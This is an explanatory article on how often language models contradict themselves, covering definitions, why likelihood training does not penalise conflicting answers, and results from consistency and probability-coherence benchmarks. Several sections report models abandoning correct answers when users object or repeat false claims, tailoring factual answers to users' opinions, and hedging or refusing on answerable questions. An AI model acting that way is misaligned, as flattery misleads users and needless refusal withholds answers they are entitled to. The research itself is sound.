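# Self-contradiction in language models: how often it happens and whether training on negative examples reduces it

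## What counts as a contradiction, and why models that predict text produce them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to choose one word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Like earlier models, they sometimes assert two things that cannot both be true.

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example. A small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text predictor, with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), could give high probability to continuations of the same prompt that directly contradicted each other. GPT-2 is very limited by 2026 standards, but current models still begin with the same kind of training. Because GPT-2 had little other training, it is a convenient model for studying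 where contradictions come from.

It is unclear whether GPT-2 made a mistake, because assigning probabilities to two possible continuations is different from asserting both. To decide, we need a definition of contradiction and some idea of what the probabilities represent.

### A strict definition

A model contradicts itself when it makes two claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true, and withdraws neither. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly the same criteria in its instructions for a judge model, a language model that grades other models' replies. The judge may report a contradiction only if it can point to two specific passages. In one of the paper's examples, a model states that a picture shows six circles, then lists three on the left and four on the right. In another, a model derives x = 3, checks it by substitution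 and gives x = 5 as the final answer.

Consistency here means only that a model's answers to logically linked questions don't contradict each other. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and always denies that Canberra is, is wrong but consistent. Usage varies. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of plausible but false or unfounded model output, lists internal contradictions separately from factual errors, but at one point defines a consistent model as one whose every answer is acceptable. The weaker definition used here lets a tester find an error without knowing the right answer, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false.

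A change of mind also doesn't count as a contradiction if the model acknowledges it. The judge in *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning, is instructed to flag a step only if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. The judge records an explicit correction as backtracking. Without that rule, a model that writes out its working and catches its own mistakes would score worse than one that never checks. A silent switch, like the one from x = 3 to x = 5, still counts as a contradiction.

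Ambiguous cases are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues exclude hedged alternatives, such as dating a bronze to one dynasty while allowing that it may belong to the next. They also exclude claims made from different viewpoints, since an object can be to the viewer's left and to its neighbour's right. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates artificial conversations with planted flaws, uses a looser rule. Its example of self-contradiction is a "primary factor" that later becomes "one of several factors". Strictly, both descriptions can be true, since a primary factor is usually one of several. The looser rule catches shifts of emphasis that could mislead a reader, but it also counts pairs that do not logically conflict. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates for the same model without either being wrong.

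Much of the software for detecting contradictions takes its labels from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if the premise makes it false, and *neutral* otherwise. Annotators apply these labels loosely. In the dialogue data that Li and colleagues used in 2019, "I despise running" counts as entailed by a speaker's remark that they do not like running, although a person can dislike running without despising it.

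### In one reply, across turns, between sessions

The definition is easiest to apply within a single reply, because both claims answer the same question in the same text. Wang and colleagues put 2,415 questions about images to 25 models, each with and without a preliminary "thinking" stage. Averaged over all 50 combinations, their judge flagged a contradiction in 2.74% of replies. The rate ranged from 0.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 34.49% for the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B, both with thinking on. The researchers selected questions that tend to provoke bad replies, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The judge was also unreliable. Its F1 score for contradictions, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 62.5%, where 100% would be perfect agreement with human annotators. A rate of 0.14% amounts to three or four replies, all of which could be the judge's mistakes.

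In a conversation, the two claims may be many messages apart, with messages from the user in between. If the user supplied new facts, the conditions have changed. If the user merely objected and the model replied that it had been mistaken, it has withdrawn the first claim. Giving way like that may be a bad habit, but it is not a contradiction. In 2020, Nie and colleagues collected contradictory conversations, some between two people and some between a person and a bot, for *I like fish, especially dolphins*, a project on ParlAI, a software platform for dialogue research.

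Contradictions between separate sessions are the hardest to notice. Unless the product has a memory, the model has no record of the other conversation and so cannot withdraw anything it wrote there. Each user sees only one answer, which may look sound, so a tester has to ask both questions and compare the answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) does this with logically equivalent versions of a question. One version might concern the rule "if it rained, the street is wet" and another its contrapositive, "if the street is not wet, it did not rain". A model also contradicts itself between sessions when it adapts its answers to the opinions users have voiced, and so gives two users with opposite opinions opposite answers to the same factual question.

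### Next-word prediction and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given all the words so far. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Likelihood training adjusts the parameters so that the texts in a training collection become as probable as possible. In the standard formula, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the quantity to maximise is the sum over all $N$ texts of the logarithm of each text's probability:

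$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(\text{text}_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The first and largest round of training, on text from the internet and elsewhere, is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. This step uses the same likelihood objective. Most developers then add a stage that raises the probability of replies that a grader scores highly.

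The software that runs a language model usually generates text by sampling. It picks the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, appends it and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ from the first word, with one beginning "yes" and the other "no".

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each word. Suppose a model gives the three words of a sentence the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their product is 0.008, the cube root of that is 0.2, and 1 divided by 0.2 is 5. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Because perplexity is averaged over words, it can be used to compare sentences of different lengths.

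### Loving and despising running

After a neutral prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", some people write that they love running and others that they despise it. A model that has learned from their writing should give both sentences a reasonable probability, because giving either one almost none would make it a worse model of what people write. Contradictory continuations of an open prompt are therefore not a fault in a pure text predictor like GPT-2.

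*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reports a small experiment that trained a small neural network on 10,000 short synthetic documents by imaginary writers. Some writers held one set of beliefs, some held another, and some had no settled view. Samples from such a network contradict one another, as the writers did. Within a single document, though, the network mostly kept to one writer's view, and it could be steered to write like a chosen kind of writer.

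A person who has just said that they do not like running rarely goes on to say that they love it, so a good predictor of human text should make that continuation improbable. Li and colleagues tested this in 2019 with their own dialogue model, which they had trained on Reddit threads and then on conversations between people. After a speaker said that they loved baseball and basketball but did not like running, the model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the contradiction was more probable. When the speaker did like running, the perplexities were 26.2 and 42.8. The model then ranked the two sentences correctly, but it gave "I love running" a slightly lower probability than it had when the speaker did not like running.

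These are examples that the researchers picked for display. Still, they had an explanation that fits the data more widely: contradictions tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict, and repeated words are easy to predict. Another of their examples has a speaker complaining that 12 years in real estate took up a lot of time. The model gave a near-copy of the complaint with "fifteen" in place of "12" a perplexity of 3.1, and a correct paraphrase 3.9. (Training against such replies, the remedy that gives their paper its title, widened the gaps considerably.)

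*Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, also notes that opposites appear in similar contexts. Crayons, walls and dogs can be black or white, and the sentences about them are nearly the same, so a system that learns from surrounding words has little to separate "black" from "white". The essay cites a test in which GPT-2 did worse than chance at preferring the sensible statement in pairs of opposites, such as needing or not needing an air conditioner on a hot day.

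Unlike GPT-2, some chatbots answer in their own name. If such a chatbot tells one user that a drug is safe in pregnancy and another that it is not, the contradiction isn't excused by the fact that people write both things, because the users asked whether the drug is safe rather than what people write about it.

### A probable sentence and a true one

The probability of a sentence appearing in text can easily differ from the probability that it is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model trained to predict text gives "heads" a probability based on how often the word appears in writing about such tosses, which includes the effect of any habit writers have of mentioning heads first. A model trained to guess the outcome correctly should say "heads" every time, and so give it a probability near 1. The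 coin's actual chance of landing heads may differ from both. The paper also gives the example that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow.

A model's probabilities also depend on wording. The same fact can be stated in many ways, and its probability is split among them, so "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" may get separate shares. Negation changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to belief. According to the LessWrong essay, GPT-2 gives "polar bears are found in the Arctic" a higher probability than the same sentence with "not found", partly because "not found" is a rarer phrase.

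The same essay describes prompting GPT-2 about the American president. With one prompt, GPT-2 mostly named Barack Obama, and with others it wrote as if Donald Trump were president. The training texts came from several years, so many were probably correct when written and did not contradict each other, because they described different dates. GPT-2 had learned both answers without tying either firmly to its date, so it could give both under the same conditions.

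Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants a model's estimate of how likely an event is should ask it to state a probability in words or figures, rather than infer one from the probabilities it assigns to its words. A tester can then compare the stated estimate with other claims, but whether it reflects a belief is a separate question. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophy paper, expresses doubt that it makes sense to speak of how strongly a language model believes something. It also questions why a system trained on inconsistent text should be expected to be logically consistent, since a model that captured such text properly would inherit its conflicts.

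The objection seems right for a pure text predictor. It is much weaker for an assistant, because developers have trained it further to give good answers and users act on what it tells them. Contradictory answers can mislead those users whether or not the model believes anything. A contradiction as defined above is a relation between claims, so a tester can check for one without a theory of machine belief.

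### Why ordinary training does not forbid contradictions

Suppose the training data hold two question-and-answer pairs, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, and that the two answers contradict each other. Their contribution to the likelihood objective is

$$\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)+\log p_\theta(y_2\mid x_2)$$

Each term rises when the model makes the corresponding answer more probable. No term contains both answers, so the sum includes no penalty for conflict between them, and a model that reproduces both faithfully gets the best possible score. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual forms of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own replies, have the same structure. The grader sees only one question and one reply, so it can't compare that reply with what the model told someone else. *Position* proposes objectives that score several answers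 together.

They also concede that consistency may emerge anyway. All of a model's answers come from the same parameters, and a model that has learned the regularity behind many examples can get the related ones right together. They write that this requires the source of the data to have such regularities, the model to be flexible enough to capture them, and the examples to cover enough cases. They doubt that more data will eliminate the remaining contradictions, because developers have used nearly all the easily obtained text and the failures persist.

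Training discourages contradictions within a single document more strongly than the two-pair sum suggests. The earlier claim is part of the context for the later one, so the model learns how often people contradict what they have just written. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows mathematically that driving down the next-word loss yields text that a test with limited computing power cannot tell apart from the training text. If such a test could spot contradictions, a model trained well enough would contradict itself within a document about as often as the training documents do. The result does not guarantee a lower rate, and it does not cover contradictions between documents.

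One would then expect the most contradictions between answers to separate questions. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of their questions correctly in the original wording, but its answers were consistent across the reformulations in only 60.3% of 350 question families. The answers of o4-mini, which OpenAI built for longer reasoning, were consistent in 96.9% of the same families. If OpenAI trained o4-mini in the usual way, one answer at a time, then the missing term allows contradictions but doesn't make them inevitable.

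## Counting contradictory answers to logically linked questions

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is Lyon larger than Nice?" and, in another session, yes to "Is Nice larger than Lyon?" Those answers conflict, whatever the sizes of the two cities. Such tests are easy to run, since a short program can compare thousands of yes-or-no answers. The results are harder to interpret, because published contradiction rates range from 0.04% of question pairs to more than half, and much of that spread comes from the choice of questions and the counting rule.

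### Designing the test

The tester starts with questions whose answers are logically related. A statement and its negation need opposite answers. So do a comparison and its swapped version, unless the two items are equal. A rule and its contrapositive need the same answer. If a model is asked to list the right options in a multiple-choice question, and separately the wrong ones, every option should appear in exactly one list.

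The tester uses the logical relation to write families of questions, each with an original and one or more variants, and records which answers are consistent with each other. The tester asks each question in a fresh session because, in a shared session, the model could copy or withdraw its earlier answer, which would change what the test measures.

A single answer to each question can't separate a settled tendency from chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers yes to a comparison, and $q$ the probability that it answers yes to the swapped version. If it has to say yes or no, two fresh answers contradict each other with probability

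$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

A model that reliably knows which city is larger never contradicts itself, because one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. A model that says yes to everything always contradicts itself. A model that answers at random has $p=q=\tfrac12$ and contradicts itself half the time, without favoring yes or no.

Random contradictions are as bad as systematic ones for someone who relies on the answers, but a researcher looking for a cause needs to tell them apart. One way is to ask each question many times and count only the pairs in which the answers lean clearly towards the same word. The threshold has to be fairly high because, with ten answers to each of two questions, a model that chose between two words at random, with equal probability, would still give the same word at least 15 times out of 20 in about 4% of pairs.

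The result is the share of question pairs, or of families of linked questions, that get contradictory answers. A family fails if any of its answers is inconsistent with the others, so larger families fail more often even when the model is equally good at every question.

### Five versions of one question

Gu and Chen call their 350 families CRTBench. Each family has a base question and four rewrites, for a total of 1,750 questions. In one family, the base question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule that rain makes the ground wet and the fact that it is raining. One rewrite replaces the rule with its contrapositive. Of the other three, one adds a negation (whether the ground is not wet), one adds two negations, and one puts the question in the passive voice. Other families have rewrites suited to questions that use "and" and "or", or "all" and "some".

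Each model answered every question once, in April 2026. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature (how random the sampling is) to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable next word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Base question | All five | Contrapositive | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
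| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

The "all five" column shows what Gu and Chen call family consistency. This measure is stricter than plain consistency, because a model that made the same mistake five times would fail it without contradicting itself.

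Some failures are expected by chance. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered all five versions as accurately as it answered the base questions, with independent errors, it would have got whole families right $0.989^5 = 94.6\%$ of the time. The actual rate was 60.3%, with a margin of error of about five points, so most of the failures come from the rewrites.

They also come from particular rewrites. The percentages imply that GPT-5.4-mini got 80 of 290 contrapositives and 54 of 350 double negations wrong, but only 4 of 300 questions in the passive voice. (The accuracy rates for rewrites can't also require a correct base answer, as the paper says they do, because o4-mini scored 99.1% on simple negations and only 98.6% on base questions.) GPT-5.4-mini gave 167 wrong answers in total, spread over 139 families, so at least 111 of those families contained exactly one wrong answer, which plainly contradicted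 the model's other answers in that family. The 26 wrong answers from o4-mini were in only 11 families, which suggests that it had more trouble with particular problems than with particular wordings.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers had mixed effects. Raising the reasoning setting on OpenAI's models from "none" to "high" increased GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% at both settings, but its score rose from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations and fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some".

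The collapse came from excessive caution. Models could also answer "Cannot be determined", and with high reasoning GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". It was wrong every time, while all its other answers in that category were right. The model also contradicted itself, because it did not hedge consistently within each family. All 40 families that failed contained a hedge, but GPT-5.4 hedged on only 24 of the 50 base questions, so in at least 16 families it answered the base question correctly and called another version undecidable.

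Instructing the models to think step by step made almost no difference. It changed GPT-5.4-mini's result by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and didn't change GPT-5.4's at all.

### Questions with "not" in them

Some failures on negated questions may come from ambiguous English rather than faulty logic. If the ground is wet, the logical answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is no, but a person might well reply "yes, it is". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2026 paper, points out that ["Is it not probable that ...?"] can sound like a request for agreement.

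The same ambiguity affects double negations. "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" can be read as asking the listener to agree that the ground is dry, and the right answer then becomes no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares questions that contain "not" with questions that use an opposite adjective, such as "incorrect" for "correct", to see how much the phrasing matters. The contrapositives in CRTBench mostly avoid the ambiguity because they reword the rule, not the question. They were GPT-5.4-mini's largest source of error.

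Open questions avoid the ambiguity of yes-or-no answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" and put each to the model separately. A model that answers "Madrid" to both has contradicted itself. When they had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated question 52.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 39.7% of the time. Rates for the six open models ranged from 37.4% to 71.1%.

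These are the newest models with a rate from any test in this section. The newest model in CRTBench is GPT-5.4, and the newest in the swapped comparisons described below is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The high rates may partly reflect models treating the "not" as a slip, since few people ask what is not the capital of Spain. The researchers did check, however, that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the rates, because the count includes only facts that the model had just got right. The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of these models and found that "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens parts that favour another answer of the same kind, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong support, the weakening is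 too small to stop the model from repeating it.

Older models had similar trouble with multiple-choice questions. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models in one prompt for the correct options and in another for the incorrect ones. Let $A$ be the set of all options, $D$ the options that the model lists as correct and $R$ the ones it lists as incorrect. The options left over after removing $R$ form a second, implied list of correct answers, $E = A\setminus R$. The inconsistency score is

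$$1-F_1(D,E)=1-\frac{2\,|D\cap E|}{|D|+|E|}$$

which the paper multiplies by 100. A score of 0 means that the two lists of correct answers are identical.

One question asks for the largest whole number $n$ for which $101\times n^2$ is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but it also listed 9, 10 and 11 as the incorrect options, which implies that 7 and 8 are correct. The chosen answer and the implied answers don't overlap, so the score is 100.

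If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, the implied correct answers would have been 7, 8 and 9, and the score would have been 50, even though GPT-4 would not have called any option both right and wrong. The score therefore counts incomplete lists as well as contradictions. Over three sets of questions, GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, averaged 80, but these figures are not the percentages of questions on which the models contradicted themselves.

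The score seems to measure a stable tendency. When Ahn and Yin replaced "correct" with "right", GPT-4's score on competition maths problems moved only from 38.7 to 38.8, and it varied by a few tenths of a point over five runs. Adding a sentence explaining "incorrect options" lowered the score. Of the six models, those that did worse on a separate test of negation also tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.67), though six models are too few to establish much.

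### How a rate fell from 15.8% to 0.37%

Successive versions of one study of swapped comparisons show how much a contradiction rate can depend on the questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare books by length, films by release date, places by latitude and so on. They mainly wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is what really leads to its answer, but their test also measures contradictions. The first version of the paper reported a rate of 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. The second version reported 5.3%, and the final one, from 2026, reports 0.37%.

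The last drop is easier to trace because the second and final versions use the same thresholds. The researchers collected ten answers to each question and ten to its swapped version. They flagged the pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word. The model also had to favour that word across the whole group of similar questions, such as those asking which of two books is shorter. If a model answered by coin toss, the first condition alone would flag 4% of pairs, and adding the second would halve that to 2%.

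The questions changed between the second and final versions. The second had 7,400 pairs, made by sorting the items and pairing neighbours, so many of the values were close together. The researchers acknowledged that many of the flagged pairs were ambiguous. The final version has 4,834 pairs. The items in each pair must differ by a minimum amount, such as two years for release dates, and at least two sources must give a value for each item. The researchers also used a language model to remove ambiguous questions, revising its instructions over five rounds of manual checks.

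| Model | Second version (%) | Final version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6 | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4 | 2.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 3.2 | 0.04 |

Changing the thresholds matters much less for a model like R1, whose rate stays between 0.1% and 0.4% over the range of settings that Arcuschin and colleagues report in detail. GPT-4o-mini has the highest rate in the final version (13.49%), and its rate varies between 9.1% and 18.1%. The order of the models stays the same throughout.

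Ambiguity can make answers look contradictory. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered no when asked whether Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It also answered no when the places were swapped. In many replies to the first question, it argued that "south of" makes no sense between places on different continents, but for the second it compared latitudes. The first no rejected the question, so both answers can be true. However, the model's reasons contradict each other, since it treated the comparison as meaningless in one session and meaningful in the other.

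Other cases are clearer. The second version describes one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was asked to compare two films' release dates. It answered yes 25 times out of 25, and 23 times out of 25 when the films were swapped. It cited different dates for one of the films, and it turned out that it could not recall that film's release date.

One of the researchers read 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2.0% of them ambiguous. Nine of the 16 rates in the final version are below 2.0%, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for all of the pairs flagged for those models. R1's rate of 0.37% amounts to 18 pairs. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question, 13 of the 18 stayed above the thresholds. This rules out chance as the explanation for most of the 18 pairs, but ambiguity could still explain them.

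The evidence is better for the weaker models. The researchers wrote another 2,650 geographical pairs, in which places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and places compared by longitude had nearly the same latitude, so that "south of" or "east of" had an obvious meaning. On these pairs, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 9.06% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 4.72%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none flagged.

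How a test treats a refusal to choose also affects the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower contradiction rate with a short thinking budget (0.04%) than with a long one (0.25%). But with the short budget, it refused or said "don't know" in at least one of its ten answers on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with the long one. It avoided contradictions in this test by refusing. CRTBench counted every hedge on "all" and "some" as an error, so GPT-5.4's hedging made it look much less consistent.

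The rate of flagged pairs also leaves out contradictions that users would meet. If a model answers a comparison and its swapped version at random, two fresh answers conflict half the time, but the pair will seldom pass the thresholds. R1's 0.37% is the share of these selected, fairly obscure comparisons on which it leaned strongly towards one word. R1 would probably contradict itself more often than that if it answered each question just once.

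### Answers behind the most probable one

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but it also hides the other answers the model might have given. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, studied this with number sequences that have more than one valid continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is to add four each time, and with 15 under another rule on the list the models received. The researchers asked for the next number in one session and the rule in another, then checked whether the rule produced the number.

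At temperature zero, the two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003 (an OpenAI model from 2022), 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers calculated that choosing at random among valid answers would have produced matches between 8% and 15% of the time. The models were also poor at assessing their own consistency. The two older ones tended to label their answers consistent when they weren't, and GPT-4 made the opposite mistake.

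Bartsch and colleagues could see the probabilities behind the answers only for text-davinci-003. That model nearly always ranked the other valid numbers above every invalid one, even though those numbers were incompatible with its first choice. They conclude that a model with a stable top answer may still give substantial probability to incompatible answers, which ordinary sampling could produce.

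The ranking supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The median log probability of the valid alternatives was about −13.8, which in natural logarithms is roughly one in a million. Invalid numbers were at about one in a billion. The model clearly distinguished the two groups, but a typical alternative would hardly ever turn up in a sample. A tester who wants to know how often users would see conflicting answers should therefore sample at the temperature that the product uses. (Asking the model to state probabilities is another way to look behind a single answer, with its own tests.)

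### Answers that change with the day or under pressure

Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with contradictions between linked questions, and belong in separate counts.

A chatbot can contradict itself by answering the same question differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), describes a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

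A chatbot's answer may change from one day to the next because the facts changed, the company updated the model, or the chatbot found a different web page. Someone testing a commercial chatbot from outside often can't rule out these causes. Daily testing is a good measure of what the public gets, but it doesn't isolate the model's own contradictions.

In the other kind of change, the model changes its answer after the user objects. *Certainty robustness*, from March 2026, measures this by following each answer with "You are wrong!"

 

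According to *Certainty robustness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 131 correct answers before the objection and 49 after it. It abandoned 93 correct answers (71%) and corrected 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133 correct answers (23%), and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of 169 (8%). The totals alone can hide abandoned answers. Llama 4 Scout rose from 73 correct answers to 77, which the paper interprets as a sign of low sensitivity to the objection. But it abandoned 14 of its 73 correct answers (19%), close to GPT-5.2's share, while correcting 18 wrong ones.

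More models give way when the pressure lasts longer. In a study that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026, researchers disputed models' initially correct answers to climate questions. All 15 models eventually adopted a user's mistaken view under repeated pressure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). This result shows that each model gave way at least once, but not what share of answers changed.

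A model that admits a mistake and changes its answer hasn't contradicted itself, but the case is less clear when it keeps switching. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) describes long conversations in which the university's researchers repeated false statements to seven older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". Each switch is a contradiction only if the model doesn't take back what it said before, and a tester has to read the replies to find out. The replies can also be hard to interpret. DeepSeek ranked as the most persuadable of the seven mainly because it tended to answer sarcastically, and the researchers could not reliably tell whether it was agreeing.

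## Testing whether a model's stated probabilities fit together

A yes-or-no answer shows which way a model leans but not how strongly, so it can hide a contradiction. In one session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Ukraine's Donbas region at the end of October 2026. In another, it gave an 80% probability that Russia would control at least 75% of the region. The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because Russia can't hold 75% of the region without holding 70%. If the model had been asked for a yes or no, it would probably have answered yes both times, and a tester would have found no contradiction.

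In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report that one model gave a 35% probability to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to there being none, a total of 123%. They report several similar pairs. The two answers are consistent if they are rounded to no and yes, but a shipping company using the probabilities would plan for a risk of either 35% or 12%, depending on how it phrased the question.

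Stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. A tester can easily check this by eye for two events, but needs a general method for dozens of linked events.

### De Finetti's theorem

The method comes from a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. It treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If a model gives an event a 35% chance, a bettor may buy a ticket from the model or sell one to it for 35 cents. De Finetti proved that the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no combination of such bets guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book. In the Taiwan example, the bettor sells the model both tickets for a total of $1.23. Exactly one of them will pay out $1, so the bettor keeps 23 cents whatever China does.

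If a single distribution produced all the prices, every bet, and so every combination of bets, would have an average profit of zero under that distribution. A combination that averages zero can't be profitable in every outcome, so coherent prices allow no Dutch book. The other half of the theorem, that incoherent prices always allow one, is more useful to a tester. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of answers that allows no Dutch book has therefore passed every possible test of coherence on those answers. As with yes-or-no answers, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so the method works even for events that are years away.

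### Arbitrage profit

Rounding alone makes many sets of answers slightly incoherent, so a tester needs to know how large the conflict is. Suppose a model states probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for $n$ events. List the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes an amount $b_i$ on event $i$, which is negative if the bettor sells. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define arbitrage profit as

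$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of placing the bets. The total stakes are limited because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

A linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, computes this score. Let $t$ be the guaranteed profit. The program looks for the stakes that make $t$ as large as possible, subject to

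$$t\le\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\ \text{ for every outcome } j,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}|b_i|\le 1$$

(Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold removes the absolute values, which aren't linear.) The calculation is fast when the list of outcomes is short, but the list can grow quickly. With four possible ranges for a stock's return each day, four days give 256 outcomes.

In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example, a model estimated probabilities for a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return falls in the wide range,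 one of the narrow tickets pays what the bettor owes on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way the bettor keeps $0.0334/3\approx0.0111$ per unit staked.

The arbitrage profit of 0.0111 also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Adding 0.0111 to each of the two narrow ranges' probabilities and subtracting 0.0111 from the wide one's makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit always equals the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any single answer. If the profit is 0.2, any coherent set of answers must differ from the model's by at least 20 percentage points in at least one answer.

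### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They gave models each stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges define, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". Each question was asked in a new session. Including the variations described below, they made 365,100 queries to 15 models.

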